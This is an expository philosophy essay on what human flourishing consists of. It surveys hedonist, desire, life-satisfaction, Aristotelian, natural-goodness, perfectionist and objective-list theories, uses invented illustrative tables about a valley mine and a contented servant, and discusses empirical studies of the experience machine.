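# Defining human flourishing: what it consists of, whose counts, over what time, and how it differs from wealth

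## What a definition of human flourishing has to settle

Human flourishing means that a person's life goes well in all its aspects. The idea comes from ancient moral philosophy, and researchers in psychology, medicine and public health now use it too, often to describe the ultimate aim of their work. But the goal of promoting human flourishing does not determine what to do until whoever adopts it has made several further choices. Two officials who share the goal can recommend opposite policies because only one of them thinks a good life consists of pleasure, or because only one counts people who are not yet born.

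In the fourth century BC, Aristotle observed in *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I* that almost everyone called the highest human good *eudaimonia* and took it to mean living well and doing well, but that they disagreed about what it was. Some said pleasure, some wealth, some honour, and the same man might say health when he was ill and wealth when he was poor.

### From eudaimonia to flourishing

Translators render *eudaimonia* as "happiness", "flourishing" or occasionally "well-being", but none of these fits exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) points out that in ordinary English each person is more or less the authority on whether she is happy. She can be wrong about whether she is flourishing, just as she can be wrong about whether she is healthy. That suits the Greek idea, since people can easily mistake luxury for living well. But plants and animals can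 also flourish, while only rational beings can have *eudaimonia*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* adds that the word's association with plants may bias the inquiry towards natural teleology, the view that each kind of living thing has an end that belongs to its nature. Someone who thinks a good life is simply a pleasant one has no reason to accept that view, but she can still use the word "flourishing" as long as nobody reads a theory of human nature into it.

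The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe brought the concept of flourishing back into English-language ethics, though she doubted it. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), she considered how Plato and Aristotle would answer someone who asks whether he might ever need to commit an injustice. Their answer would be, roughly, that a human being flourishes, as a human being, by being good, and that anything needs what makes it flourish, so a person needs to act justly even where injustice would bring him other advantages. Anscombe saw a huge gap in this argument. Filling it would require an account of human nature, of action, of what sort of characteristic a virtue is and above all of flourishing, which she thought the most doubtful of these concepts. She wrote that it is hard to believe that a man who is hungry, poor, friendless and in pain is flourishing, as Aristotle had admitted.

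Eleven years later, *Human Flourishing* (1969) looked to psychiatric writers for the more definite idea she had demanded. It covered the flourishing of an individual, of a community, and of an individual in spite of his community. Some authors still use "flourishing" so broadly that it includes the condition of a person's community and surroundings.

For present use the epidemiologist VanderWeele (2017), in *On the promotion of human flourishing*, is a good guide. He takes flourishing to be a state in which every aspect of a person's life is good. He grants that people will fill this in differently, and proposes five domains that he thinks most of them would include whatever else they added:

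- happiness and life satisfaction
- mental and physical health
- meaning and purpose
- character and virtue
- close social relationships

He picked them because people generally value each one as an end and almost everybody wants it. The list is a minimum, and he says a religious person would almost certainly add communion with God. The Global Flourishing Study, a survey across many countries, builds on much the same domains.

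Read literally, the definition describes an ideal, since hardly anyone's life is good in every aspect. Policymakers choose among imperfect lives, so they need to know which of two such lives goes better. VanderWeele's proposed questionnaire yields an ordering because it adds up the scores from all the domains, though he says he has no clear way to weight one domain against another. Adding the scores is a convenience that the definition does not support.

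### Moods and morals

A good mood is neither necessary nor sufficient for a life that goes well. Moods are short-lived, whereas flourishing concerns how someone's life is going, usually over a long stretch. Even a hedonist, who holds that only pleasure and pain matter, would not judge a life by one cheerful afternoon. VanderWeele argues that satisfaction with life is not enough either. A satisfied person may be utterly depraved, have no meaningful relationships, or depend entirely on narcotics, and he doubts that anyone would call such a person flourishing. His cases show that the word ordinarily covers more than satisfaction, but they are weaker as an argument about what is good for people, since someone who thinks that only satisfaction matters will accept that these lives are going well, odd as that sounds.

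Moral goodness is harder to separate from flourishing. Philosophers most often use "well-being", or its synonym "welfare", for how well a life goes *for the person living it*. If I give money to a development charity, the gift may be morally good, and good for the people who receive the help. Whether being morally good is also good for me is a separate question, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on well-being. Aristotle and VanderWeele both include virtue in flourishing, and they may be right, but that is a claim about what benefits people, and it needs an argument. A critic of Aristotle can agree that a virtuous man is a fine specimen of humanity and still deny that he is doing what is best for himself. Including virtue in the definition rules out this objection without answering it, and makes it impossible to discuss Anscombe's friendless man.

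All this relies on a difference between "good" and "good for", which the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore rejected in 1903. He argued that when I say pleasure is good for me, I can mean only that the pleasure I get is good or that my getting it is good, so "for me" adds nothing. According to the encyclopedia, Moore assumes what he set out to prove, that plain "good" is enough for every evaluation. The serenity of a Vermeer is a kind of goodness, but nothing is good *for* the painting, whereas a life can go well or badly for the person living it. Anyone comparing policies will want to keep the distinction, because a policy that makes someone worse off is a loss for that person, whatever it does to the amount of good in the world.

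### Intrinsic and instrumental good

In a person's life, an intrinsic good is something good for that person in itself, while an instrumental good is good only for what it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* gives "for its own sake" and "in its own right" as other phrases philosophers use for intrinsic value.

Aristotle argued that something must be worth wanting for its own sake, because if people chose everything for the sake of something else, the chain would never end and desire would be "empty and vain". This does not show that every chain ends in the same place, and Aristotle allowed that there might be several ends. To find them, he suggested asking whether we would still choose a thing if nothing came of it. We would not choose flutes, nor would we choose wealth, which he calls "merely useful". We would still choose honour, pleasure,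 reason and the virtues, though we also choose them for the sake of happiness. He held that happiness is the only thing people always choose for itself and never as a means.

The same thing can be both part of a good life and a means to something else. Health, for example, may be part of a good life and also allow someone to work. Theories disagree about which goods are valuable in themselves and which are only means. Hedonists think friendship is valuable only through the pleasure it gives and the pain it prevents, while others think having friends makes a life better in itself.

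The sorting prevents double counting. Suppose a pay rise buys a woman better food, the food improves her health, and she enjoys being healthy. Counting the money, the food, the health and the enjoyment as four separate benefits overstates how much she gained. VanderWeele offers one measure that covers only his five domains and a longer one that adds financial and material stability. He says money is not an end, but people with stable resources are more likely to keep doing well, so the longer measure may be better in practice. That is reasonable as long as people using the score remember that it includes money as a predictor.

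### Five choices

A full definition of human flourishing has to settle which things are good for a person in themselves, and why. Philosophers usually sort the answers into hedonism, on which the good is pleasure and the absence of pain; desire theories, on which it is getting what one wants; and objective list theories, which name several goods, such as knowledge and friendship, that need not reduce to either. A hedonist and a desire theorist might both approve of an enjoyable evening, the hedonist because it was pleasant and the desire theorist because the person wanted it. They would disagree about whether it is good for a man to get what he wanted if he feels nothing.

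A definition must also settle whether one account fits everyone. Most philosophers assume it does, though some would give children a different one. Aristotle denied that a boy could be happy at all, because he is too young for the activities that make up happiness. He thought that people who call a boy happy are congratulating him on his prospects.

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon doubted in 1998 that anyone would produce a theory of well-being. He thought that personal relationships and success in one's rational aims help make a life go well, but that no theory could explain what unites such goods and how they compare, because so much depends on context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people do weigh such goods in everyday cases, such as when considering a highly paid job many miles from friends and family. This seems right, but a person can turn down the job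 without being able to say how much better the other life is, and many arguments about policy depend on the size of the difference.

Even if everyone agreed about what is good for a person, a definition would still have to settle how to judge a whole life from its good and bad moments. The obvious method is to add them up, but some philosophers think a life that improves is better than one that declines, even when both contain the same total. Aristotle thought flourishing required "a complete life", writing that one swallow does not make a summer. He cited Priam, the king of Troy, who prospered for most of his life but came to a wretched end. Philosophers therefore distinguish momentary well-being, how someone is doing at one time, from lifetime well-being, how well the whole life goes. Some hold that only lifetime well-being makes sense.

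A definition also has to settle whose lives count. Aristotle raised a related problem when he said that a person's good takes in parents, children, wife, friends and fellow citizens. He thought there had to be a limit, because extending the list to ancestors, descendants and friends' friends would go on forever, but he left the matter for another occasion. He was asking how far one person's good extends, whereas anyone who decides for a community has to ask whose good to count. The living clearly count. The dead had plans and wishes, some of which the living can still thwart. Some people not yet born will exist whatever the community does, and others will exist only if it makes a particular decision.

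Once it is clear who counts, gains to some people have to be weighed against losses to others. This requires aggregation, which means combining the flourishing of several people into one ranking of outcomes. One can add up everyone's well-being, average it, or give more weight to gains for people who are badly off. A definition of what makes one life go well does not settle which method to use. Aristotle said that it was finer to secure the good for a city than for one man, but this does not settle how to weigh two citizens' interests when they conflict.

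The remaining choice is how much weight to give future well-being. A benefit fifty years from now may deserve less weight because it might never arrive, or because the people who get it will already be well off. Pure time preference gives later well-being less weight merely because it is later, even when the benefit is certain and the recipients are no better off than people today.

Someone could make all five choices and still not know what anyone is permitted to do. For instance, a person can hold a very demanding view of the good life and also accept a strict liberal rule against forcing it on others. Moral philosophers also disagree about whether only well-being ultimately matters, or whether people's rights and what they deserve matter in themselves.

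### A mine or an orchard

One example illustrates all of these choices. The people of a valley must decide whether to open a mine or keep an orchard. The numbers are invented, and all except those in the last row represent lifetime well-being.

| | Mine | Orchard |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, living | 90 | 60 |
| Ben, living | 40 | 60 |
| Cleo, born in fifty years either way | 30 | 60 |
| Four more people, born in fifty years only if there is a mine | 10 each | never exist |
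| Dov, now dead, who planted the orchard and wanted the valley to keep it | wish defeated | wish fulfilled |
| Total yearly income of the living | 200,000 | 140,000 |

Zero stands for a neutral life, and negative numbers stand for lives that are worse for the person than no life at all, such as a life of unrelieved agony. The four extra people therefore have lives that are slightly better than neutral.

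We can assign the well-being figures only after making the first two choices. A hedonist and an Aristotelian could give Ana different numbers even if they agreed on every fact about her job and friends. So could two hedonists who disagree about whether it matters that a life improves as it goes on. Using the figures also means assuming, against Scanlon, that well-being can be expressed as a number, and that Ana's 60 and Ben's 60 represent the same level of well-being.

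Two of the rows have words in place of numbers. With the orchard, the four extra people never exist, and writing 0 for them would treat their absence as a neutral life that somebody lived. Dov has no number in either column because philosophers dispute whether events after someone's death can change how well their life went.

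## Theories that rest on pleasure, desire or satisfaction

The British philosopher Derek Parfit introduced the division of theories of well-being into hedonism, desire theories and objective lists in 1984. Clark, in *Philosophical taxonomies of well-being*, objects that it leaves out important theories, such as the theory that a life goes well when the person living it is satisfied with it. He also calls the objective list category a catch-all for theories that fit nowhere else, and points out that some views belong in two categories, such as the view that a thing benefits a person only if it is worthwhile and she enjoys it.

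According to theories of pleasure, desire and satisfaction alike, how well a person's life goes depends on her own experiences or attitudes. To measure how well Ana's life in the valley is going, we would have to find out what she feels, what she wants or what she thinks of her life.

### Pleasure minus pain

Hedonists think only pleasure and pain determine how well a person's life goes. A thoroughgoing hedonist also thinks pleasure is good because it is pleasant. Someone could accept the first claim but think pleasure is good because it fulfils human nature.

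The simplest version is Jeremy Bentham's, from 1789. He measured an experience mainly by its intensity and how long it lasts. If p(t) stands for the intensity of what a person feels at time t, positive for pleasure and negative for pain, then her lifetime well-being W is

W = ∫ p(t) dt

taken over her whole life. An hour at +4 makes up for three hours at −1, with something to spare. Anything she never feels adds nothing. The American philosopher Shelly Kagan imagined a happy businessman who believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when all of them are deceiving him for their own gain. As long as he never finds out, Bentham has to say that his life is as good for him as it would be if they meant it. That is hard to believe, but the thought behind hedonism is a strong one. If something makes no difference to how a person's life feels, it is not obvious how it could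 do her any good.

Bentham's sum also faces the objection that a dull life can count as better than a fulfilled one just by lasting longer. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a soul in heaven chooses between eighty years as a fulfilled human being and life as a barely sentient oyster, which can last as long as the soul likes. Suppose the human life contains 1,000 units of pleasure a year and the oyster's contains one. The human total is 80,000, so by Bentham's sum an oyster that lives 80,001 years has the better life. Some people accept this, but many others say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived.

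John Stuart Mill answered that pleasures differ in quality as well as in intensity and duration. He thought the pleasure of reading Shakespeare was more valuable than any amount of basic animal pleasure, and his evidence was that people who know both kinds choose it. The usual objection is that Mill has stopped being a hedonist, because if reading Shakespeare is better by more than the amount of pleasure it gives, something other than pleasantness must make it better. A defender can consistently reply that the nobility of a pleasure makes it more pleasant, but it is hard to see how, and it is simpler to say that nobility is good in itself. Mill would then be closer to Aristotle than to Bentham, and Clark finds important affinities between Mill and Aristotle.

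Hedonists also have to say what pleasure is. Bentham tended to think of it as a kind of sensation, but eating a hamburger and playing water polo do not seem to share a sensation. Some philosophers therefore define pleasure as any experience that the person wants to continue. This definition covers all the cases, but it makes hedonism hard to tell apart from a desire theory.

### The experience machine

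In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described a machine that could give a person any experience she liked. She would think she was writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in and expected his readers to agree. If plugging in would be a mistake, well-being depends on more than how life feels, and every theory that bases it only on mental states is false.

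The experience machine argument can't rest only on how many people value contact with reality, since most people value wealth too, and it doesn't follow that wealth is good in itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the most convincing version is an inference to the best explanation. Most people value contact with reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that it really is good for them. The argument weakens if something else explains why they refuse the machine.

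One candidate is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, cites studies in which researchers randomly gave students a mug or a chocolate bar and then let them swap. If only the students' preference between the two items had mattered, about half should have swapped, but only about a tenth did.

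De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested for this bias by reversing Nozick's case. He asked undergraduates to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a computer program, and to say whether they would unplug. About two dozen students answered each version. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54 per cent of those told nothing about their real life wanted to return to it, compared with 13 per cent of those told they would be in a maximum-security prison and 50 per cent of those told they would be a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

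In the Monaco case, the artist's life is real and presumably very pleasant, so hedonists and people who value reality should both choose it, but half the students turned it down. De Brigard concluded that people favour the life they already have, and that their reaction to Nozick's machine is not evidence that they value reality. He argued similarly in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025). But the groups were so small that three students changing their minds would shift a result by about 12 percentage points. The philosopher Basil Smith also suggested in 2011 that the students were not irrational, because leaving the machine meant losing everyone they knew.

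A reversed case is also biased, but in favour of the machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) therefore looked for a case that favoured neither side. He surveyed first-year marketing and philosophy students, each of whom saw one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who saw Nozick's original scenario, 66 chose reality. About a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that the scenario ruled out, such as a worry that the machine might not work properly.

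In the version of Nozick's story that Weijers altered most, the student chooses for a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in the machine and half in reality. Boris had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine, and about 55 per cent of students chose it for him. According to the figures in *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019), removing distractions from the story raised the machine's share by 16 percentage points, choosing for a stranger added 12, and splitting Boris's past evenly added another 12. The even split tests status quo bias most directly, and it accounts for less than a third of the total increase.

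In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) noticed a flaw in the Boris case, which is that life in the machine was also far more enjoyable. A student could therefore choose it while still believing that reality matters, only less than a great deal of pleasure. Rowland made the two lives equally happy and asked 81 people online to choose between them, and 73 chose reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this result is nearly worthless because nobody could answer that the lives were equally good. That seems too harsh, because Rowland had asked people to explain their choices and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. If many had been indifferent, they would presumably have split about evenly.

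Hedonists have a better reply. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that only pleasure matters should still pick the real life when the pleasure is equal, since reality might be worth something and choosing it means giving up no pleasure. Even slight doubt about hedonism could therefore explain why Rowland's respondents chose as they did.

In his 2019 talk, Weijers described two newer surveys. In the first, 140 Americans considered a tidied version of Nozick's case, and 42 per cent agreed to plug in. In the second, he told another 101 that all their family and friends had already plugged into machines of their own, and 68 per cent agreed. Apparently much of what people want from reality is the other people in it, which weakens Nozick's emphasis on reality as such. But this does little to support hedonism, because the machine offered enhanced copies of the same people in both surveys and most of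 the first group still refused.

The experiments make it unsafe to dismiss hedonism just because most people refuse to plug into the experience machine, but they don't show that hedonism is true. Hedonists can also explain the refusal without giving up their view. People who believe that reading or friendship is valuable apart from pleasure probably enjoy it more, so the belief is useful even if it is false. But one can explain away almost any intuition this way, including those that support hedonism.

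### Getting what one wants

Desire theorists have a simpler objection to the experience machine. A woman who wants to write a great novel wants to actually write it, and the machine only makes her think she has. On a desire theory, her life goes well to the extent that the world is as she wants it to be, whether or not she knows it. Pleasure counts only if she wants it. But some people do want to plug in, and a desire theorist has to say that they would be better off in the machine.

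Economists had a practical reason to favor desires over pleasure. Pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, but economists could observe choices, infer preferences from them, and use money to measure how well those preferences were met.

It is difficult to say which desires count. If they all do, we can improve a life by creating desires and fulfilling them. Parfit imagined a drug, in free and endless supply, that gives no pleasure but makes the user wake every morning with a strong desire for it. If each fulfilled desire counts for 1, forty years of addiction add 14,600 to the value of a life, even though they do the addict no good. One remedy is to count only global desires, which concern a person's life as a whole or some large part of it. Most people want not to be addicts, so on this version the addiction would not improve their lives.

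But global desires can rest on ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan brought up as a monk who could leave to become a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no conception of either life, but he might be better off as a gardener. Many desire theorists therefore count only the desires a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts. The American political philosopher John Rawls raised a difficulty for this view with the example of a brilliant mathematician who knows all about her options and still wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some defenders accept that if there is nothing wrong with her, counting grass is the best life for her.

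Parfit raised another problem for desire theorists with an example that is often retold as a meeting on a train. He meets a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and strongly wants him to recover. Much later, when Parfit has forgotten him, the stranger recovers. If every desire counts, Parfit's own life has improved, which is absurd. Counting only informed desires doesn't solve the problem, because the wish didn't depend on ignorance. The natural response is to count only desires about one's own life, but it is hard to say which those are. A mother's wish that her grown-up son should do well is about his life, and most mothers would say that it is about theirs too. It is similarly hard to say whether Dov's wishes for his orchard after his death were about his own life.

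The American philosopher Chris Heathwood has proposed that what matters is believing that you are getting what you want. On this view, Parfit is no better off when the stranger he met and forgot recovers, since he never hears of it. But the view also makes life in the experience machine attractive again, because people inside it would believe they were getting what they wanted.

Desire theories also face a general objection, which goes back to Aristotle, that they have the explanation backwards. People want to write a great novel because they think it would be a good thing to do, rather than thinking it good because they want to do it. This is convincing for novels but much less so for preferring strawberry ice cream to vanilla, where the desire does seem to come first.

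### Wants that shrink

People's wants also depend on what they can get. In 1983 the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster compared this to the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. Elster was troubled that the fox's wants change without the fox noticing, so that satisfying them seems a poor guide to what is good for the fox. He did not object to people deliberately training themselves to want what they can have.

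The Indian economist Amartya Sen applied this problem to poverty. People who have long been poor or dominated by others may learn to want little and take pleasure in small comforts. If we judge their lives by pleasure or fulfilled desire, we underestimate how deprived they are. Sen cited a health survey in Bengal in 1944, just after a great famine, in which many widowers but hardly any widows called their health poor or indifferent. The survey recorded what people reported, so it counts more against relying on self-ratings than against desire theories. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about Indian women who had put up with violent husbands or unequal pay as part of being a woman. She and Sen both concluded that we should judge lives partly by what people are able to do and be.

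Desire theorists often reply that a woman who knew her alternatives would want more than she does. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a desire theory has to count desires the person actually has. If she doesn't want schooling, giving it to her fulfils no desire of hers. Anyone who says it benefits her anyway has adopted an objective list and is using hypothetical desires to find out what belongs on it.

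The philosopher H. E. Baber argued in 2007 that many of the women used as examples in this literature do want better lives and are choosing the best option open to them, so their preferences have not adapted. That may well be true of a wife who stays because she has nowhere to go, but her argument does not apply to a person who has really stopped wanting anything else.

A desire theorist can also compare her life with the one she could have had, in which she would have wanted more and got more of it. This sounds right, but it counts new desires, once fulfilled, as a gain, which is what looked wrong about Parfit's drug. Critics of adaptation also need to avoid dismissing every case of it. Someone who goes blind and comes to love a different kind of life has adapted too, and few people would say her contentment doesn't count.

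### Being satisfied with one's life

According to life satisfaction theories, a life goes well when the person living it judges that it is going well overall. Pleasures and fulfilled desires matter only as much as that person thinks they do. Such a theory can explain why a painter who would be happier as an accountant may still be better off painting in poverty, if he is sure that this life is the better one for him.

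In 1996 the Canadian philosopher L. W. Sumner defended the best-known version of the satisfaction theory, which he called authentic happiness. He held that a person's satisfaction determines her well-being only if it is informed and autonomous. A woman who is satisfied because she wrongly believes that her husband adores her is happy but lacks well-being. To be autonomous, a person's judgement must be her own and not the result of manipulation. Sumner also applied this requirement to people who are satisfied because they have adapted to oppression.

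Daniel Haybron, an American philosopher who studies happiness, has two objections to life satisfaction theories. He doubts that most people have a settled way to add up the good and bad in their lives, so their overall judgement is largely arbitrary even by their own standards. He also thinks that being satisfied means finding one's life good enough, and a person can reasonably feel that way about a life that is going badly, on the grounds that things could be worse. The British philosopher Michael Plant answers that if individuals are the authorities on their own lives, they can weigh the good and bad however they like. On the second point, defenders can ask people how well their lives are going and leave out the word "satisfied". That answer seems to me to fix only the wording of the question, because an arbitrary judgement would still be a poor measure of how well a life is going.

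Plant argues that the life satisfaction theory is a form of desire theory. To judge her life as a whole, a person has to compare it with something, and the only candidate seems to be her global desires, meaning what she wants from her life as a whole. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) presents this as a possible reading and notes that most philosophers treat the two theories as distinct. If Plant is right, Parfit's scheme already covers life satisfaction. But a person can judge her life good without wanting it. A depressed woman, for example, may sincerely think that her life is going well by every standard she accepts, and care about none of it.

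Either way, Plant thinks the theory fails, because on this theory a person could make her life go as well as possible just by lowering her standards. She could decide that all she wants from life is to have hair. Sumner's conditions don't prevent this, since she might decide it freely and with full information. The theory also can't explain how well life is going for a dog or a baby, who cannot judge their lives as a whole.

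### A contented servant

Suppose Irena is fifty and has been a servant in one household since childhood. Her employer decides where she lives and whom she meets, and she stopped wanting anything else long ago. The numbers below are invented, and the units differ from row to row.

| Theory | What counts in Irena's life | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bentham's hedonism | 12 waking hours a day at +3 and 4 hours at −2 | +28 a day |
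| Mill's hedonism | The same hours, with few higher pleasures | Low, but no exact figure |
| Actual desires | 10 desires of equal strength, 9 fulfilled and 1 frustrated | 8 |
| Informed desires, if she must really have them | As above, without 3 fulfilled desires that depend on ignorance | 5 |
| Desires she would have with full information | The remaining 7, plus 6 new ones, all frustrated | −1 |
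| Life satisfaction | Her own rating | 8 out of 10 |
| Sumner's authentic happiness | Her rating does not count, because her upbringing produced it | None |

Sumner can refuse to accept Irena's rating of 8, but he has no other score to replace it with. Most people who hear her story want to say that her life is going badly, which requires a standard other than her own judgement. The row that gives −1 uses such a standard, but only by counting desires she does not have.

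Bentham can give her a score of +28 and still disapprove of her situation, because he would compare that score with what she would feel if she were free. She would probably have been much happier elsewhere at twenty, but she might not be at fifty, with no savings and no friends outside the house.

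## Theories that rest on objective goods, human nature or capabilities

Aristotle looked to human nature for a standard that doesn't depend on what a person like Irena feels or wants. Other philosophers draw up a list of goods, or ask what a person is really able to do and be.

### Aristotle's function argument

Aristotle admitted that calling happiness the highest good sounds like a platitude. To give a clearer account of happiness, he asked what the function of a human being is. The Greek word for function, *ergon*, can also mean "task" or "work".

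Aristotle starts from roles that plainly have a function. The good of a flute-player or a sculptor lies in doing the role's characteristic activity well. This is hard to deny, but it concerns flute-players only in that role, and a brilliant flute-player may still have a miserable life.

Aristotle then claims that human beings have a function too. He supports this mostly by asking, rhetorically, whether man is born without a function when carpenters and tanners have one, as do the eye, the hand and the foot. This is the weakest step in the argument. A carpenter has a function because people want things made of wood, and an eye has one because the body needs sight, but being human is not a trade, and a human being is not an organ of something larger. A defender can take "function" to mean only the kind of activity that makes up a human life. This makes the claim easier to accept, but it also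 makes it less clear why anyone should care about performing the function well.

To find the human function, Aristotle sets aside what humans share with other living things. Plants also grow and take in food, and horses and oxen also perceive. This leaves an active life guided by reason. The philosopher Bernard Williams objected in 1972 that many other things set humans apart, such as lighting fires and killing animals for fun. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*, reason matters because it gives us the potential to live a better life than other species can. This answers Williams's examples, but it relies on a view about which lives are better, which the argument was meant to provide.

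Aristotle argues that the human good requires using reason, because a person has the capacity to reason even while asleep. He compares this to the Olympic Games, where the crown goes to those who compete and not to the strongest people present. A good lyre-player, he adds, does the same thing as any lyre-player but does it well, which takes excellence, and translators render the Greek word for excellence as "virtue". He concludes that the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, over a complete life.

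Even if every step holds, a critic can still doubt that virtue is good *for* the virtuous man. The encyclopedia describes another common complaint, that nothing so far shows that justice or courage is among the excellences a person needs, since a swindler may reason very well. Aristotle was lecturing to people who already had a good upbringing, and he may have intended only an outline to fill in later. He adds that a just man enjoys acting justly, as a lover of horses enjoys horses. If so, virtue requires less sacrifice than the critic supposes, but this will not persuade anyone who doesn't already love justice.

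Aristotle's theory seems to explain simply what is wrong with Irena's life. Her employer makes the decisions she would otherwise make by her own reasoning. Aristotle himself might not have agreed, since he believed that some people cannot deliberate and are therefore slaves by nature. Someone who bases the human good on human nature can be badly wrong about what that nature is and who has it.

### Luck

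Aristotle defines happiness as virtuous activity, but he thinks people also need friends and money as instruments for it, and that a man who is very ugly, or alone and childless, is not very likely to be happy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this by opportunity, since someone without friends or power finds few chances to act virtuously and accomplishes little when he does. This explains the need for money well, but it is less convincing for a father whose children have died, because he has lost more than an opportunity to be a good father. Aristotle seems to see this too, and writes that great misfortunes "crush and maim happiness" because they bring pain as well as hindering activity.

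Aristotle thought luck had limited power over happiness. Minor good or bad fortune makes no real difference. A happy man can never become miserable, because he will never do anything hateful or mean, but if he suffers as Priam did, he will not be blessed either. This leaves room for a man who is neither happy nor wretched. If he recovers his happiness at all, Aristotle thinks it will take a long time and many splendid successes.

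*Luck and ethics*, a chapter on Greek ideas about fortune, draws from a Greek poem the more radical idea that things outside our control partly constitute human excellence itself. Aristotle accepts part of this, because people need a decent upbringing to become virtuous and do not choose their parents.

Scholars also disagree about whether Aristotle considered friends and wealth parts of happiness or only conditions for it. *Wishing for Fortune, Choosing Activity* reports that some readers think he widened his definition of happiness after giving the function argument. Anyone who measures flourishing has to choose between these views, because if friends matter only as a means to virtuous activity, a score that adds friends to the activity counts the same benefit twice.

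### Natural goodness

The British philosopher Philippa Foot tried several times to connect virtue with human needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) recounts her 1959 argument that people need the virtues much as they need the use of their limbs, because whatever they want, they usually have to get it among other people who can help or obstruct them. The hard case for this argument is what she called the tight corner, in which a person who acts justly will lose his life or everything he has. She replied that we should judge the general disposition to be just rather than each act, but by 1972 she had given up the claim that morality and self-interest coincide.

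In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Philippa Foot began with plants and animals. Deep roots are good in an oak because of what they do in the life of oaks. Moosavi's *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection* traces the idea to the American philosopher Michael Thompson, who studied sentences such as "bobcats breed in the spring". The sentence is true even though some bobcats don't breed, and we can infer that something is wrong with those that don't. Foot added that lacking a trait is a defect only if the trait plays a part in the creature's life. A peacock's bright tail attracts mates, so a peacock without one is defective, but a blue tit without the blue patch on its head isn't, because the patch has no such role. She thought we judge the human will in the same way. People depend on being able to trust one another, so she considered a person who breaks promises lightly defective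 in the way that a shallow-rooted oak is.

The obvious objection is that biology does not provide the norms Foot's theory needs. Moosavi describes critics who cite research on the evolutionary advantages of infanticide, domination and prejudice against outsiders. If what is naturally good for humans is whatever helped them survive and reproduce, all three may be good and justice may not be. Other scientists dispute some of this research, but a defender of Foot should not have to wait for the result, since hardly anyone thinks a new finding about early humans could show that cruelty is a virtue.

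A separate objection comes from gene-centred accounts of evolution. A trait's biological function may be to spread the genes behind it, which can harm the animal. That function would then be a poor guide to whether the animal flourishes.

The philosophers Micah Lott and John Hacker-Wright reply to critics that humans live by practical reason, so knowing what is good in a human life requires knowing which actions are justified, and evolutionary psychology doesn't show that. Settegast likewise thinks that early critics misread Foot by treating her as a biologist. The reply handles some cases well. *Naturalistic Moral Realism and Evolutionary Biology* gives the example of childlessness, where being unable to reproduce is a defect but choosing not to isn't necessarily a defective choice, because the human good differs from that of plants and animals.

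But the more the theory relies on practical reason, the less the comparison with oaks and bobcats contributes. Moosavi presents this as a dilemma. If biology determines what is naturally good, the results may conflict with morality, and if moral judgement determines it, the theory no longer shows that morality is part of nature. Jessy Jordan accepts that Foot's standard doesn't come from what is empirically typical of humans, but denies that this is a serious problem. He may be right as far as defining flourishing is concerned, since a definition doesn't have to explain where morality comes from. However, defining flourishing still requires a way of finding out what is good for people, and the comparison with oaks helps very little with that.

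Foot also had to explain how being a good human being benefits anyone. She discussed letters from young men whom the Nazis executed for opposing them. They gave up long and perhaps comfortable lives, so in one sense they sacrificed their happiness. Foot thought in another sense they did not, because they could not have been happy after going along with the Nazis. This is plausible for those men, but a more ordinary person might have gone along and still been happy for the next fifty years.

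### Developing human nature

Perfectionism is the view that the best life develops human nature to a high degree. In *Perfectionism* (1993), the Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka defines human nature as the properties that are essential to humans and that they have as living things, rather than the properties peculiar to humans. This definition excludes lighting fires, which isn't essential to being human, and taking up space, which rocks also do. The remaining properties are the body, theoretical reason and practical reason, so the goods are physical excellence, knowledge and the successful pursuit of aims.

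Hurka also argued that a belief is worth more when it explains many others, so understanding a law of physics is worth more than knowing how many grains of sand are on a beach. He ranked aims similarly, by how much of a person's activity they organise.

Hurka's theory has the awkward implication that a severe headache is bad only if it interferes with some excellence, so someone who worked through it just as well would have lost nothing of value. Adding pleasure and pain to the theory would fix this, but human nature would then no longer explain all of the goods. Hurka also thought people ought to develop their natures whether or not doing so makes them better off. He did not present perfection as an account of what is good *for* a person, so using the theory to define flourishing requires a further argument.

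### Lists

An objective list theorist can accept the goods that perfectionists value without deriving them from human nature. In 1980, the Australian legal philosopher John Finnis named seven goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. His list omits pleasure. He held that the seven are self-evident, at least to people with enough experience to understand them, and that none is more basic than the others.

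Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposes six goods: achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Only friendship is on both lists. Fletcher suspects that when knowledge seems good for someone, the benefit is the achievement of finding something out or the exercise of an intellectual virtue, so listing knowledge too would count the same benefit twice. He gives the goods no weights and leaves what makes a life worse for other work.

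He also denies that hedonism is a different kind of theory, because a hedonist has a list with one item, pleasure. If an ascetic who avoids pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul feels some anyway, a hedonist has to say that it is good for him, although he doesn't want it. Desire theorists, by contrast, explain what makes things good but leave open which things are good.

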